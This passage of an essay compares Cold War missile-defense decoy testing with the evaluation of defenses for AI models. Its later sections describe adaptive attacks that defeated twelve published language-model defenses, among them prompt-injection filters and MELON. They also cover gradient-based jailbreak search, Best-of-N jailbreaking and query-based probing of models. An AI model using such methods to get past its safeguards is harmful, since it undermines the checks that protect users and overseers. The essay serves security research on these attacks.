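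The contractors had already noticed the rising decoy and worried that it might mislead the software in a later test. TRW changed the model that generated the expected features, and the software then gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. Engineers routinely make such corrections after an early experiment, but TRW could tell how to correct the model only because it knew which object was the mock warhead.

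Two outside groups had checked the software, but neither could settle the matter. A team of scientists from government-funded research centers rewrote the software's main functions and got essentially the same results as TRW. But the team used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, and TRW's own simulations of what the objects should look like. The team predicted that the software would succeed in a coming intercept test if the objects deployed as expected.

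The other group, Nichols Research Corporation, had used simulated warheads and decoys. GAO's companion report, *Missile Defense: Review of Allegations about an Early National Missile Defense Flight Test* (2002), explains that Nichols gave the software perfect knowledge of the features each simulated object would display. The software met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases, which Nichols attributed to the relative simplicity of the simulated threat. Both groups cautioned that such perfect knowledge might not be available in a real attack.

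Even the Americans' own decoys did not behave as expected. One balloon inflated only partly and ended up in the wrong place, and a small warhead replica moved differently than planned. In a study that December, Boeing and TRW recommended using fewer objects in the next test, partly because each extra object increased the risk that something would look different from the software's predictions. Limiting the number of objects is a sensible way to plan an experiment, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

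The program manager went further than they proposed and used only two objects in the first intercept tests, a mock warhead and one large balloon. The original plan was to use the same nine objects as the sensor flight. An independent panel had advised the program to show first that it could hit a simple target, because that was hard enough. According to GAO, one senior official objected that the system needed a more complete test. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle would fly, also wanted to keep all nine objects, because it was confident of picking out the warhead and would otherwise have to revise its software.

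The program could defend this order of work if harder tests followed, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019), they did not. It says that the sensor flights of 1997 and 1998 showed that the kill vehicle could not tell some objects from the mock warhead, and that later tests used decoys that looked nothing like the mock warhead. The first claim contradicts the contractors' account of 1997, and the congressional investigators did not establish which was right. The second agrees with what the American Physical Society group found about the intercept tests.

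Adding objects does not necessarily make a test harder. The program flew more balloons in its eighth test, in March 2002, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys and Discrimination In Test IFT-8* (2002) argued that they did not make it harder to tell the warhead from the decoys, because the defense still had detailed information about how every object would look to its sensors.

### Iraqi missiles in 1991

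An opponent does not have to be clever to surprise a defense. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the missiles and lightened the warheads to increase their range, which caused many of the missiles to break apart as they came back through the atmosphere. American Patriot interceptors had to find the warhead among the falling pieces and hit it even though it could swerve or spiral on its way down.

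The missiles' breakup was a side effect of poor engineering, not a countermeasure designed by Iraq, but it still caused serious trouble for a defense whose testers had prepared for missiles that held together. The Army first claimed that Patriot had been very successful but later lowered its estimates, and critics argued that Patriot had destroyed few warheads or none. Patriot's software also had a timing error, a separate problem that contributed to the system's failure to engage a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Programmers could have found the timing error by studying the program, but not the Iraqi missiles' tendency to fall apart.

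The case is some evidence that unseen conditions can defeat a tested defense. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because an accident may help the attacker or hurt him. Iraq's missiles, for example, also became less accurate when they broke up.

### If a learned model did the sorting

TRW's software compared each object with expectations that engineers had generated beforehand. A learned model's expectations would come from training examples, but there would be few or no real examples of Soviet, Russian or North Korean decoys. The model's makers would have to train it largely on signals from American test decoys or on simulations.

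The surrogate threat would then shape the model itself as well as determine its test scores. As Ilyas and colleagues showed with photographs, training makes a model use anything that predicts the label. If every American balloon came from the same factory and had the same seam, a model might learn to recognize balloons by the seam. It would then do extremely well on new balloons from that factory, and the test would not reveal that another country's balloons had no seam.

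This matters for the planned Golden Dome if its designers use a learned model for sorting. The published assessments discussed earlier rely on flight tests of the older ground-based system, so they don't show how well such a model would work. A useful test would include decoys from a group that supplied none of the training data, which is close to what the Army panel recommended in 1989.

### From a list of attacks to an attack on the defense

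Researchers who build defenses for learned models also need a surrogate threat. For language models, they often use a published list of jailbreaks or prompt injections that worked on earlier models, and report what share still work against the new defense. The attacks in this static test are real, which is an advantage over American-made imitations of Soviet decoys, but their inventors designed them to beat earlier models rather than the defense being tested.

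An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat the particular defense being tested. Nasr and colleagues recount the long history, in research on images, of the difference between tests that use adaptive attacks and tests that don't. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of the nine depended on an effect that made attacks fail without making the model much safer. The three researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

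One example is a defense that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. An attacker who follows the slope of the loss first tests a small change, such as raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53. This has no effect because both values round to 0.5. The slope seems to be zero everywhere, so the search stops and the test records a successful defense. But raising the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the slope, use the result to choose which way to change the pixel, and then change it enough to alter the rounded value.

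The makers of such a defense may honestly believe that it works because the best-known attack failed when they ran it. But their test shows only that this attack cannot find a way through, and one may still exist.

By 2020, many researchers had accepted that they should test their defenses with adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defenses, whose authors had generally tried to do this, and defeated all of them. The authors had apparently attacked their own work too weakly. This looks like the conflict of interest that worried the Army panel, although the result would be the same if they had simply failed to think of stronger attacks.

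### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing has since become worse. Attacks on image classifiers are easy to automate, so a researcher can at least run a strong standard one. Automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable. Researchers therefore use published lists of attacks, or briefly run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense.

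To find out how much this matters, they attacked 12 published defenses, each with a method chosen to suit it. In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some inputs, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch.

The attacks fell into four families. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help the attack succeed. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes attacks and is rewarded for the ones that do well. Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a language model produce variations on the best. People write the attacks in the fourth family, and more than 500 of them took part in an online competition.

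In the table, an attack success rate is the share of a benchmark's cases in which the attack achieved its goal.

| How the defense works | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording that stresses the user's request or discourages harmful answers | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on examples of known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Has a separate model flag suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
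| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other measured differently |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The gap is clearest where both figures come from the same benchmark. Against two of the defenses that add wording, the benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.

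The exception in the last row is a defense that gives the model a small secret task to see whether a piece of text distracts it. For this defense, the researchers measured how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Its accuracy was above 80 percent, about the same as with no defense.

Results for MELON, the other defense in that row, help separate two of the critics' premises, that attackers know the defense's design and that they keep trying. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text rather than the user. Attackers who knew nothing about the second run succeeded in 76 percent of cases. When they knew the design, they made their instructions take effect only in the normal run, and the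 rate rose to 95 percent. Knowing the design helped, but repeated attempts without that knowledge were enough for most of the successful attacks. This fits Parnas's version of the argument, in which the opponent need not have studied the software.

### How much the twelve results prove

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's procedure, and the tasks and benchmarks differed. The filter that limited attackers to a 71 percent success rate is not necessarily better than the one that let through more than 90 percent of attacks on another model.

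Nasr and colleagues also put no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was. They point out that security researchers usually make the same assumption. A defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the way a good cipher is. But a company might reasonably pay for a filter that makes a five-minute attack take a day, and these figures do not show how often filters do that. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against casual attackers.

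On a selected set of cases, the human participants succeeded every time, while an automated search program succeeded 69 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the program misses attacks, but weak evidence that a typical person is a better attacker, because the human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people.

None of this makes the original claims correct. Reporting a success rate of 1 percent suggests to readers that attacks rarely work, and a single search that succeeds 95 percent of the time is enough to show otherwise. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand because the programs that normally score such tests can be fooled. They looked at only 12 defenses, so the result may not hold for every defense, but those 12 covered several quite different ideas.

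Selection before publication may explain part of the gap. A researcher whose new defense does badly on the standard list of attacks will probably change it or give up, so most published defenses do well on the list. Some were also trained on similar attacks. A score near zero is therefore almost a requirement for publication, and readers can learn little from it about which defenses would survive an attack designed for them.

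### Who should do the attacking

The Army panel wanted decoy builders who did not answer to the designers of the defense. Nasr and colleagues seem to give academic researchers the opposite advice. They tell researchers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, because the inventor is often in the best position to find the weak points. Inventors know most about where to look but would prefer to find nothing. Outsiders want to find weak points but know less about where to look, so the obvious remedy is to give them the inventor's knowledge. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to companies, saying they should tell human testers about every defense in the system.

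Missile defenders could follow that advice only in part. An independent American team could study the full design and build the most deceptive decoys it could think of, but each flight would cost millions of dollars and the team might get only a few tries a year. The small rockets that the 1989 panel preferred cost about $3 million each, and the panel asked for about six flights a year. Testers of a language model can attack the actual product thousands of times before it is released.

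The fourth premise, that no realistic test is possible beforehand, is therefore mostly false for language models. But testers still cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

But repeated attacks give testers some idea of how many kinds of attack they are missing. If the last hundred people in a competition are still finding kinds that the first four hundred missed, there are almost certainly more to find, and *u* in the earlier formula is large. If they find nothing new, *u* is probably smaller, at least for attackers like them. The designers of SDI had no comparable way to estimate how many Soviet tactics they had failed to imagine.

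## Who moves last, and what each move costs

Even if testers could list every possible attack, they would still have to guess which one the opponent would use. The critics' third premise is that the opponent chooses an attack after learning how the defense works. A small invented example shows how much that knowledge helps the opponent.

### Committing first

A defender can build either of two defenses, and the attacker has two attacks. The table gives the share of warheads that each defense stops.

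| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 95% | 20% |
| Defense B | 20% | 95% |

The defender has to build first. If the attacker learns that the defender has built A, the attacker uses attack 2, and A stops only 20 percent of the warheads. If the defender has built B, the attacker uses attack 1, with the same result. A defender whose choice is known can therefore count on stopping only 20 percent, although either defense would stop 57.5 percent in a test that used the two attacks equally often.

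The defender can do better by building both and tossing a coin just before the battle to decide which to switch on. The attacker may know both designs, and may know about the coin, but does not know how it landed. Whichever attack arrives, the expected share stopped is

½ × 95% + ½ × 20% = 57.5%.

A biased coin would do worse than a fair one. If the defender switches on A with probability *q*, the defense stops 20 + 75*q* percent of attack 1 and 95 − 75*q* percent of attack 2. The attacker will choose the attack with the lower percentage, which is highest when the two are equal, at *q* = ½. No other way of choosing between A and B can guarantee more, because an attacker who also tosses a fair coin limits either defense to an average of 57.5 percent. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could switch on the matching defense and stop 95 percent.

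So the same weapons stop 20, 57.5 or 95 percent of the warheads, depending on what each side knows. The 57.5 percent is an average. If one coin toss decides for the whole defense, it stops either 95 percent of the warheads or 20 percent. If there is a separate toss for each of hundreds of satellites, the total will probably be close to 57.5 percent, which would still let about 4,250 of 10,000 warheads through.

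Keeping the coin flip secret also doesn't help against an attack that beats both designs. If a third attack cuts both A and B to 10 percent, the guarantee falls to 10 percent. Randomizing protects the defender against an opponent who knows the design, but not against attacks the designer failed to anticipate.

SDI's supporters did have one good use for a hidden choice. Once the warheads are coasting, the defense can calculate where they will land and decide which targets to protect. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 missile silos, and the defense has 40 perfect interceptors. If it stops one warhead at each of 40 silos, it saves none of them, because the second warhead gets through. If it picks 20 silos and stops both warheads at each, it saves all 20. The attacker doesn't know which 20, so it has to send extra warheads to all 100. This tactic works for silos but is much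 less attractive for cities.

### Moves that take years

In peacetime, neither side has a last move. Strategists call the mistake of judging a weapon as if the other side would never respond the "fallacy of the last move." The Office of Technology Assessment expected the survival of any space-based defense to depend heavily on a continuing competition between American and Soviet weapons and countermeasures. Which side is ahead when a war starts therefore depends on how long each response takes.

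The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published two papers in 1985 arguing that the Soviet responses would be slow. Thomas Krebs, who had recently been the Pentagon's chief analyst of Soviet space warfare capabilities, wrote one of them, *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*. He pointed out that Soviet designers could not know which features to build into their missiles until they knew where the American program was heading. This was a fair point at the time, because the Americans did not know either. *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a White House directive that told officials how to describe the program, said it was too early to speculate about whether a defense would be based on the ground or in space.

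The other paper, *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (Heritage Foundation, 1985), was by Francis Hoeber, a defense consultant. He estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to deploy faster-burning missiles after learning which defense the United States had selected. American engineers could spend those years preparing for the new missiles.

The 1989 Army panel, by contrast, thought the decoys might be ready before the defense was. The two estimates are compatible because Hoeber was writing about a new fleet of missiles, while the panel was writing about devices that fit on existing ones. If both are right, the Soviet Union would have taken longer to counter a boost-phase defense than a midcourse one.

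Soviet officers could have waited until the morning of the attack to decide how many decoys to release and in what order. The attacker moves last on tactics like these, regardless of how the peacetime competition has gone.

### Nitze's test

If each side can always answer the other, it matters whose answers are cheaper. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, made this a rule in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, lists his three conditions for deploying a defense: it had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. If the new technologies failed these tests, Nitze said, "we are not about to deploy them."

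The Soviet Union was then arguing that SDI would force it to build more missiles. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, called the tension between SDI and arms reductions "the central problem" in a note from that month, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. Nitze's third condition addressed this problem. If every new Soviet warhead cost more than the defense needed to stop it, Soviet planners would have no reason to start a race. The White House adopted the condition in a May 1985 directive, describing it as "much more than an economic argument" because some kinds of defense encourage an opponent to try to overwhelm them and others discourage it.

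Some invented prices show how the test works. Suppose a warhead, with its share of a missile, costs $10 million, and an interceptor that always hits costs $6 million. The defense passes. Now suppose the attacker adds ten balloons to each warhead at $100,000 apiece, raising the attacker's cost to $11 million. A defense that cannot tell balloons from warheads needs 11 interceptors, which cost $66 million, so it fails. If its sensors reject nine of the ten balloons, it needs two interceptors, which cost $12 million, and it still narrowly fails. The interceptor's price is the same in every case, and the result changes with how well the sensors tell balloons from warheads.

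Some people in Washington doubted that the test was honest. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, said the criteria were meant to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they were meant to prevent an early, imprudent deployment. In *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon thinks Nitze knew that the ambitious defenses could not pass, and that his opponents could hardly object to such reasonable-sounding conditions.

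Pentagon officials did object, but in private. In *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, Fred Ikle told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in 1986 that the program had accepted "unjustifiably difficult criteria." A defense had to be cost-effective against countermeasures "we have only imagined," a requirement the Pentagon applied to no other weapon. Weinberger separately worried that simply comparing the cost of one interceptor with that of one warhead would rule out any initial deployment, because the first interceptor has to carry the cost of all the satellites and radars.

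In January 1987, William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council staff called Weinberger's worry legitimate, but they thought dropping the test would do severe political damage (*Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*). They had brokered what they called an uneasy compromise, which kept the principle but deleted the specific cost comparisons from policy guidance. Since nobody had to produce the numbers, a defense could hardly fail the test that remained.

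Ikle was right that the test is hard to apply, because someone has to estimate the cost of Soviet devices that nobody has seen and how many interceptors each would use up. This is the surrogate threat problem again, now applied to costs. His complaint is weaker as a reason for dropping the test, because most other weapons did not come with a promise to make an opponent's missiles obsolete.

### One or two percent

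The Soviet scientists estimated that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. If they were right, the defense would fail Nitze's test. Hoeber called the estimate perhaps the most extreme statement on the subject and noted that it came from a Soviet source.

His objections were mostly about weight. A faster-burning missile needs more fuel for its size, so it carries fewer warheads, and the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles to deliver the same number. Most existing Soviet missiles could not be converted. The big liquid-fueled SS-18, for example, burned too slowly to finish its boost at low altitude. Even balloons were more complicated than they sounded, since each would need delayed inflation, a heater and small jets to control its attitude.

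Krebs added that the countermeasures interfere with each other. Shielding a missile against lasers uses weight that could have gone to decoys. Releasing warheads while still in the atmosphere would protect them from an attack on the bus that carries them, but the missile could not then release light balloons, because the air would drag them back. Spinning a missile would triple the time a heat laser needed to destroy it, but would not protect it from a weapon that destroyed it by impact.

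He also reported the physicist Robert Jastrow's calculation that if 100 satellites could stop 80 percent of an attack by 1,400 missiles, 200 could stop the same share of an attack by 7,000. The defense easily passes Nitze's test on those figures, since 100 more satellites would cancel out 5,600 more missiles. But the calculation depends on where the missiles are. Satellites circle the Earth, and only those near the launch sites can fire, so an attacker who puts the new missiles in one region forces the defender to add more satellites. Krebs acknowledged this but replied that moving the missiles would be prohibitively expensive.

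Hoeber assumed that the attacker would answer a defense with more real warheads. If the defense stops half of the incoming warheads, three per target give the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, of getting at least one through. He estimated that this would cost the Soviet Union at least six times as much as the defense cost the United States. Against a defense that stops 90 percent, he thought the attacker would need eight to ten warheads per target. By the same formula, ten would succeed only 65 percent of the time, so if anything he understated his case. His argument is weaker in assuming that the defense stops the same percentage however many objects arrive, and that every extra object costs as much as a warhead, when it might be a decoy balloon.

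The Soviet figure is hard to check because it is a percentage of the defense's cost, which the two sides disputed. Critics spoke of a trillion dollars, a figure Hoeber said somebody had pulled out of the air. He cited $60 to $100 billion for a boost-phase defense combined with protection for silos. One or two percent of a trillion dollars is $10 to $20 billion, which might buy a lot of decoys, but the same share of $60 billion is only about $1 billion, too little for a new missile force. The Heritage papers make a good case that the heavier countermeasures would cost far more than the Soviet scientists implied, but a much weaker case that balloons would.

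### What the Soviet government did

For a long time, outsiders could only guess which of these countermeasures the Soviet Union meant to build. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* answers much of that question using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

The first large Soviet response was to copy the Americans. On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two research programs. D-20 covered missile defenses on the ground, and SK-1000 covered weapons in space, including ones to attack American satellites. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country decided to deploy its own defense. Many of the projects were years old, and Podvig thinks the defense industry had relabeled them because SDI made it easier to get money.

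The showpiece was a space laser called Skif. In May 1987 the industry hurriedly launched a test version with most of its weapon experiments canceled. The rocket worked, but a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system kept it from reaching orbit. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

The change of direction came after the October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered large cuts in missiles and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry how to speed up work on countermeasures. The following summer, they proposed two programs. "Protivodeystviye," or "counteraction," was a plan for getting missiles through a defense, and the government approved it on August 8, 1987. "Kontseptsiya-R" was a plan for attacking the satellites.

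Protivodeystviye was much like the American critics' lists. It included engines with a shorter burn, heat-absorbing coatings, spinning missiles, new penetration aids and maneuvering warheads. Designers also had a more original idea, which was to give a missile several second stages, eight for the SS-18, that would separate early and turn one large target into many before the boost phase ended. They calculated that this would reduce the missile's carrying capacity only slightly. Hoeber and Krebs had both assumed that the bus would stay a single target until it began releasing warheads.

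The Soviet Union never put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into its missiles. According to Podvig, they were mostly contingency plans, for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty that limited missile defenses. The timing was also wrong, because a generation of new missiles was already in production and the next was not due until the mid-1990s. The CIA (1987) reported in November of that year that it knew of no major new Soviet weapons program in response to SDI, and it judged that Moscow believed it could wait until at least the early 1990s. A few related projects did reach flight tests, including a gliding warhead that flew twice in 1990, and one upgraded anti-satellite system entered service in 1991.

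Krebs predicted in 1985 that the Soviet Union would probably not pursue such countermeasures vigorously. He was partly right, but he expected the cost to deter Soviet leaders. Podvig found that they considered the measures affordable but did not move beyond planning them because they did not yet need them.

This is fairly good evidence for the third premise. The Soviet government planned to move second. It based its technical assessments on what Podvig calls detailed knowledge of the projected capabilities of SDI systems, and it held its countermeasures back until there was an American system to counter. Waiting was also cheap, because the Soviet Union could pay for draft designs while the United States had to pay for research on the defense. Soviet planners knew what SDI was expected to do, but nothing in Podvig's account suggests that they knew how its software would distinguish a warhead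 from a balloon. These documents therefore don't support the stronger form of the premise, in which the opponent learns the algorithms.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Soviet estimates put Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of the cost of D-20 and less than 1 percent of the cost of SK-1000. These percentages compare one Soviet program with two others, not with SDI, so they don't confirm the scientists' similar figure of 1 to 2 percent. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable.

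Nobody found out whether the Soviet countermeasures would have worked against an American space-based defense, because neither side deployed what it had planned. The estimates of the several-stage missile's chances of getting through come from its own designers, who had as much reason to be optimistic as the American briefers did.

### Classification as a game

In machine learning, Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues set out the order of moves in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), nine years before the first papers on attacking deep networks. Their main example was spam. A spammer can add or replace words to get a message past a filter, but each change has a cost, so the spammer will make changes only if getting through is worth more than they cost. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the spammer's best set of changes against an ordinary filter. They then built a filter that allowed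 for the possibility that any message was spam altered in this way, and it did much better than the ordinary one.

The order of moves helps explain the good result. In this game, the spammer responds to the old filter and the new filter responds to the spammer, so the defender moves last. In the two-by-two example, moving last makes the difference between 20 percent and 95 percent. A spammer who knew about the new filter would choose different changes, and Dalvi and colleagues left that longer game largely unsolved.

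Aleksander Madry and colleagues put the attacker last in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trained a network to solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the other symbols mean what they did before, and the part in brackets is still the attacker's problem. The defender chooses the parameters that make the attacker's worst damage smallest on average. This is a minimax problem, and training a model this way is called adversarial training. In practice, the defender attacks a batch of pictures using the current parameters, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures, and repeats.

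In the two-by-two example, a minimax defender would look for a third design, C, that stopped 50 percent of either attack. C is worse than A against attack 1 and worse than B against attack 2, but it guarantees 50 percent even if the attacker knows the design. Madry and colleagues accepted a similar tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, their network labeled about 87 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95 percent for a normally trained one. Under attack, it got about 46 percent right, while the normal network got almost none.

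The guarantee covers only the changes that the formula allows. Adversarial training with a limit on each pixel prepares a network for attackers who respect that limit. Gilmer and colleagues altered the background of images to defeat a digit classifier that had passed tests with this kind of limit. In machine learning, the set of allowed changes is the surrogate threat. The search used in training may also miss the worst allowed change, although Madry and colleagues started it from many random points and kept reaching similar losses.

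The machine learning argument assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model. Cryptographers have worked on this basis since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Designs leak, and nobody can measure how much an opponent has learned, so it is safer to rely on one small secret that is easy to change. The coin in the two-by-two example is such a secret, at least for a single battle, but it may not protect against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

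Bethe and colleagues predicted what the Soviet Union would learn, whereas researchers who test a learned model assume, as a rule of the test, that the attacker has full knowledge of it, whether or not real attackers do. That assumption is true of models whose developers publish the parameters. It often overstates what an attacker knows about a company's private model, though most attacks on MELON worked even without full knowledge.

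### What an attack on a model costs

Adversarial training multiplied the defender's computing by roughly eight on CIFAR-10, where Madry and colleagues ran seven attack steps for every training update. An attacker can run twenty steps against one picture on an ordinary computer in moments. But the defender has to train the network only once and can then use it against every attacker.

For language models, developers more often add filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that one set of filters increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24 percent. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared the effort needed to attack two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a jailbreak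 that worked across a range of forbidden biological questions on the first model, and more than seven hours on the second.

The fortyfold increase in attack time and the one-quarter increase in computing come from different studies, and nobody has published what the second developer spent to gain those seven hours. A defender who achieved both results together would seem to pass Nitze's test comfortably, but the test assumes that every additional attack costs something. A missile builder has to pay for new balloons with every warhead, whereas a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and anyone who reads about it can then copy it for free until the developer repairs the model.

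## How an attacker searches for a weakness, with and without feedback

A team that spends seven hours looking for a jailbreak sees the model's response to every attempt, which helps the team choose the next one. Soviet planners could never have gotten such feedback on SDI, because the finished defense would have faced a Soviet attack for the first time in an actual war.

A combination lock shows how much feedback helps an attacker. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief who tries them in order needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, the thief can set one wheel at a time and needs at most 40 tries. A thief who gets a single try and hears no clicks has to find the combination some other way, such as by studying the owner.

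### What Soviet planners could test

Soviet planners had their own physics, intelligence and test ranges. According to Podvig, Soviet industry had already worked on lasers and other beam weapons, apparently with mixed results, so it had some idea how hard the American task was. A government commission under Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000.

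The Soviet Union was also building a new missile defense for Moscow. In March 1987 its developers flew the first test interceptors at Sary-Shagan, a range in Kazakhstan. Other Soviet projects studied sensors for telling warheads from decoys. Soviet engineers could therefore, in principle, have flown a new decoy past Soviet radars to see whether it fooled them.

A Soviet test of a decoy would have used a surrogate defense, much as American tests had to use a surrogate threat. A decoy that perfectly matched a warhead in the test would also have fooled American radars that took the same measurements. But the Soviets could not have learned from the test which measurements the American software combined or where it set its threshold. A designer who hoped to save weight with a cruder decoy would therefore not have known whether it would still fool the American defense.

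### What an attacker can learn from a model

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the parameters and can calculate gradients. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and see either the model's output scores or, at the most restricted level, just its final answers. An attacker who cannot test attacks on the target can still practice on a similar model and hope that the attack also works on the target.

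| What the attacker has | Where the attacker searches | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Inputs to the target | The gradient, which shows how every small change would affect the loss |
| Output scores | Inputs to the target | Whether the score for the desired answer rises or falls |
| Final answers only | Inputs to the target | The answer itself, or a rating of how close it came |
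| A similar model | Inputs to the similar model | Signals from the similar model, and nothing from the target |

The earlier example of a linear classifier shows how these differences affect the number of queries an attacker needs. The classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each input by 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can work out the best attack without querying the model. An attacker who sees only the total score can raise one input at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After about 10,000 queries, this attacker knows the sign of every weight and can build the same attack.

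An attacker who sees only the label can still find the sign of each weight, but first needs an image close to the boundary, because changing one input moves the score by only 0.0001 and almost never changes the label. Suppose the attacker has two images with different labels, one scoring 0.5 above the boundary and the other 0.5 below it. The attacker can blend them, check the label, and adjust the blend, halving the range that contains the boundary each time. After 14 queries, the attacker has a blend less than 0.0001 above the boundary. Lowering one input of this blend changes the label if that input's weight is positive, but not if it is negative. Another 10,000 queries reveal every sign, so hiding the score adds only 14 queries to the attack.

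Deep networks are not linear, so a search of this kind takes more work and may fail. Text is harder still, because nobody can blend two words. Even with full access to the parameters, attackers on language models need a lot of trials. The best-known gradient-based attack comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It looks for a string of about 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that will make the model answer a request it should refuse. The gradient suggests which tokens to replace, and the program tries many of the suggestions on the model and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues describe a standard run as 500 steps with 512 queries at each step:

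500 × 512 = 256,000 queries.

If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings. The search tries almost none of them, and it can succeed only because it uses the gradient to narrow down which ones to try. The 1989 Army panel wanted six test flights a year, and at that rate 256,000 trials would take more than 42,000 years.

Output scores help an attacker even when every attempt fails. If a change in wording lowers the probability of a refusal from 98 to 97 percent, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but the attacker knows the change helped. An attacker who sees only the answers gets a refusal both times. The text of a refusal can still reveal something. If the bookshop's chatbot refuses to discuss "the ending" of one novel but refuses to discuss any part of another, a customer learns which questions it treats as more sensitive. Automated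 attacks often use a second language model to rate the answers, which provides a rough score to guide the search.

Developers can withhold the model's scores. They can also limit the number of queries, a restriction that Gilmer and colleagues include among the possible rules of the game. Neither step helps much against an attacker who first searches for a weakness on a similar model. This attacker is in much the same position as Soviet engineers testing decoys on their own radars, except that each test costs almost nothing.

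### A thousand attempts

An attacker who learns nothing from failure can still succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, *p* is 0.001. A thousand attempts give the attacker a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of success, or about 63 percent. A hundred attempts give about 10 percent, and 10,000 make success almost certain. A defense that stops 99.9 percent of attempts is therefore very good against an attacker who gets only one, but poor against an attacker who can run thousands with a script in an afternoon.

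Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. They took 159 requests that a model should refuse and repeatedly sent each one with random changes that left it readable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to a single unaltered request 0.6 percent of the time. It answered 41 percent of the requests at least once within 100 altered versions of each, and 78 percent within 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 89 percent within 10,000. A hundred tries per request against GPT-4o cost about $9 in total and succeeded on half the requests.

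Luck played a large part in these successes. When the researchers sent a successful altered request again, it worked only about 20 percent of the time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, repeating the unaltered request 500 times barely raised the success rate, because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. At the ordinary temperature, repetition helped, but altering the request each time succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often on the three models the researchers compared.

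### When attempts are not independent

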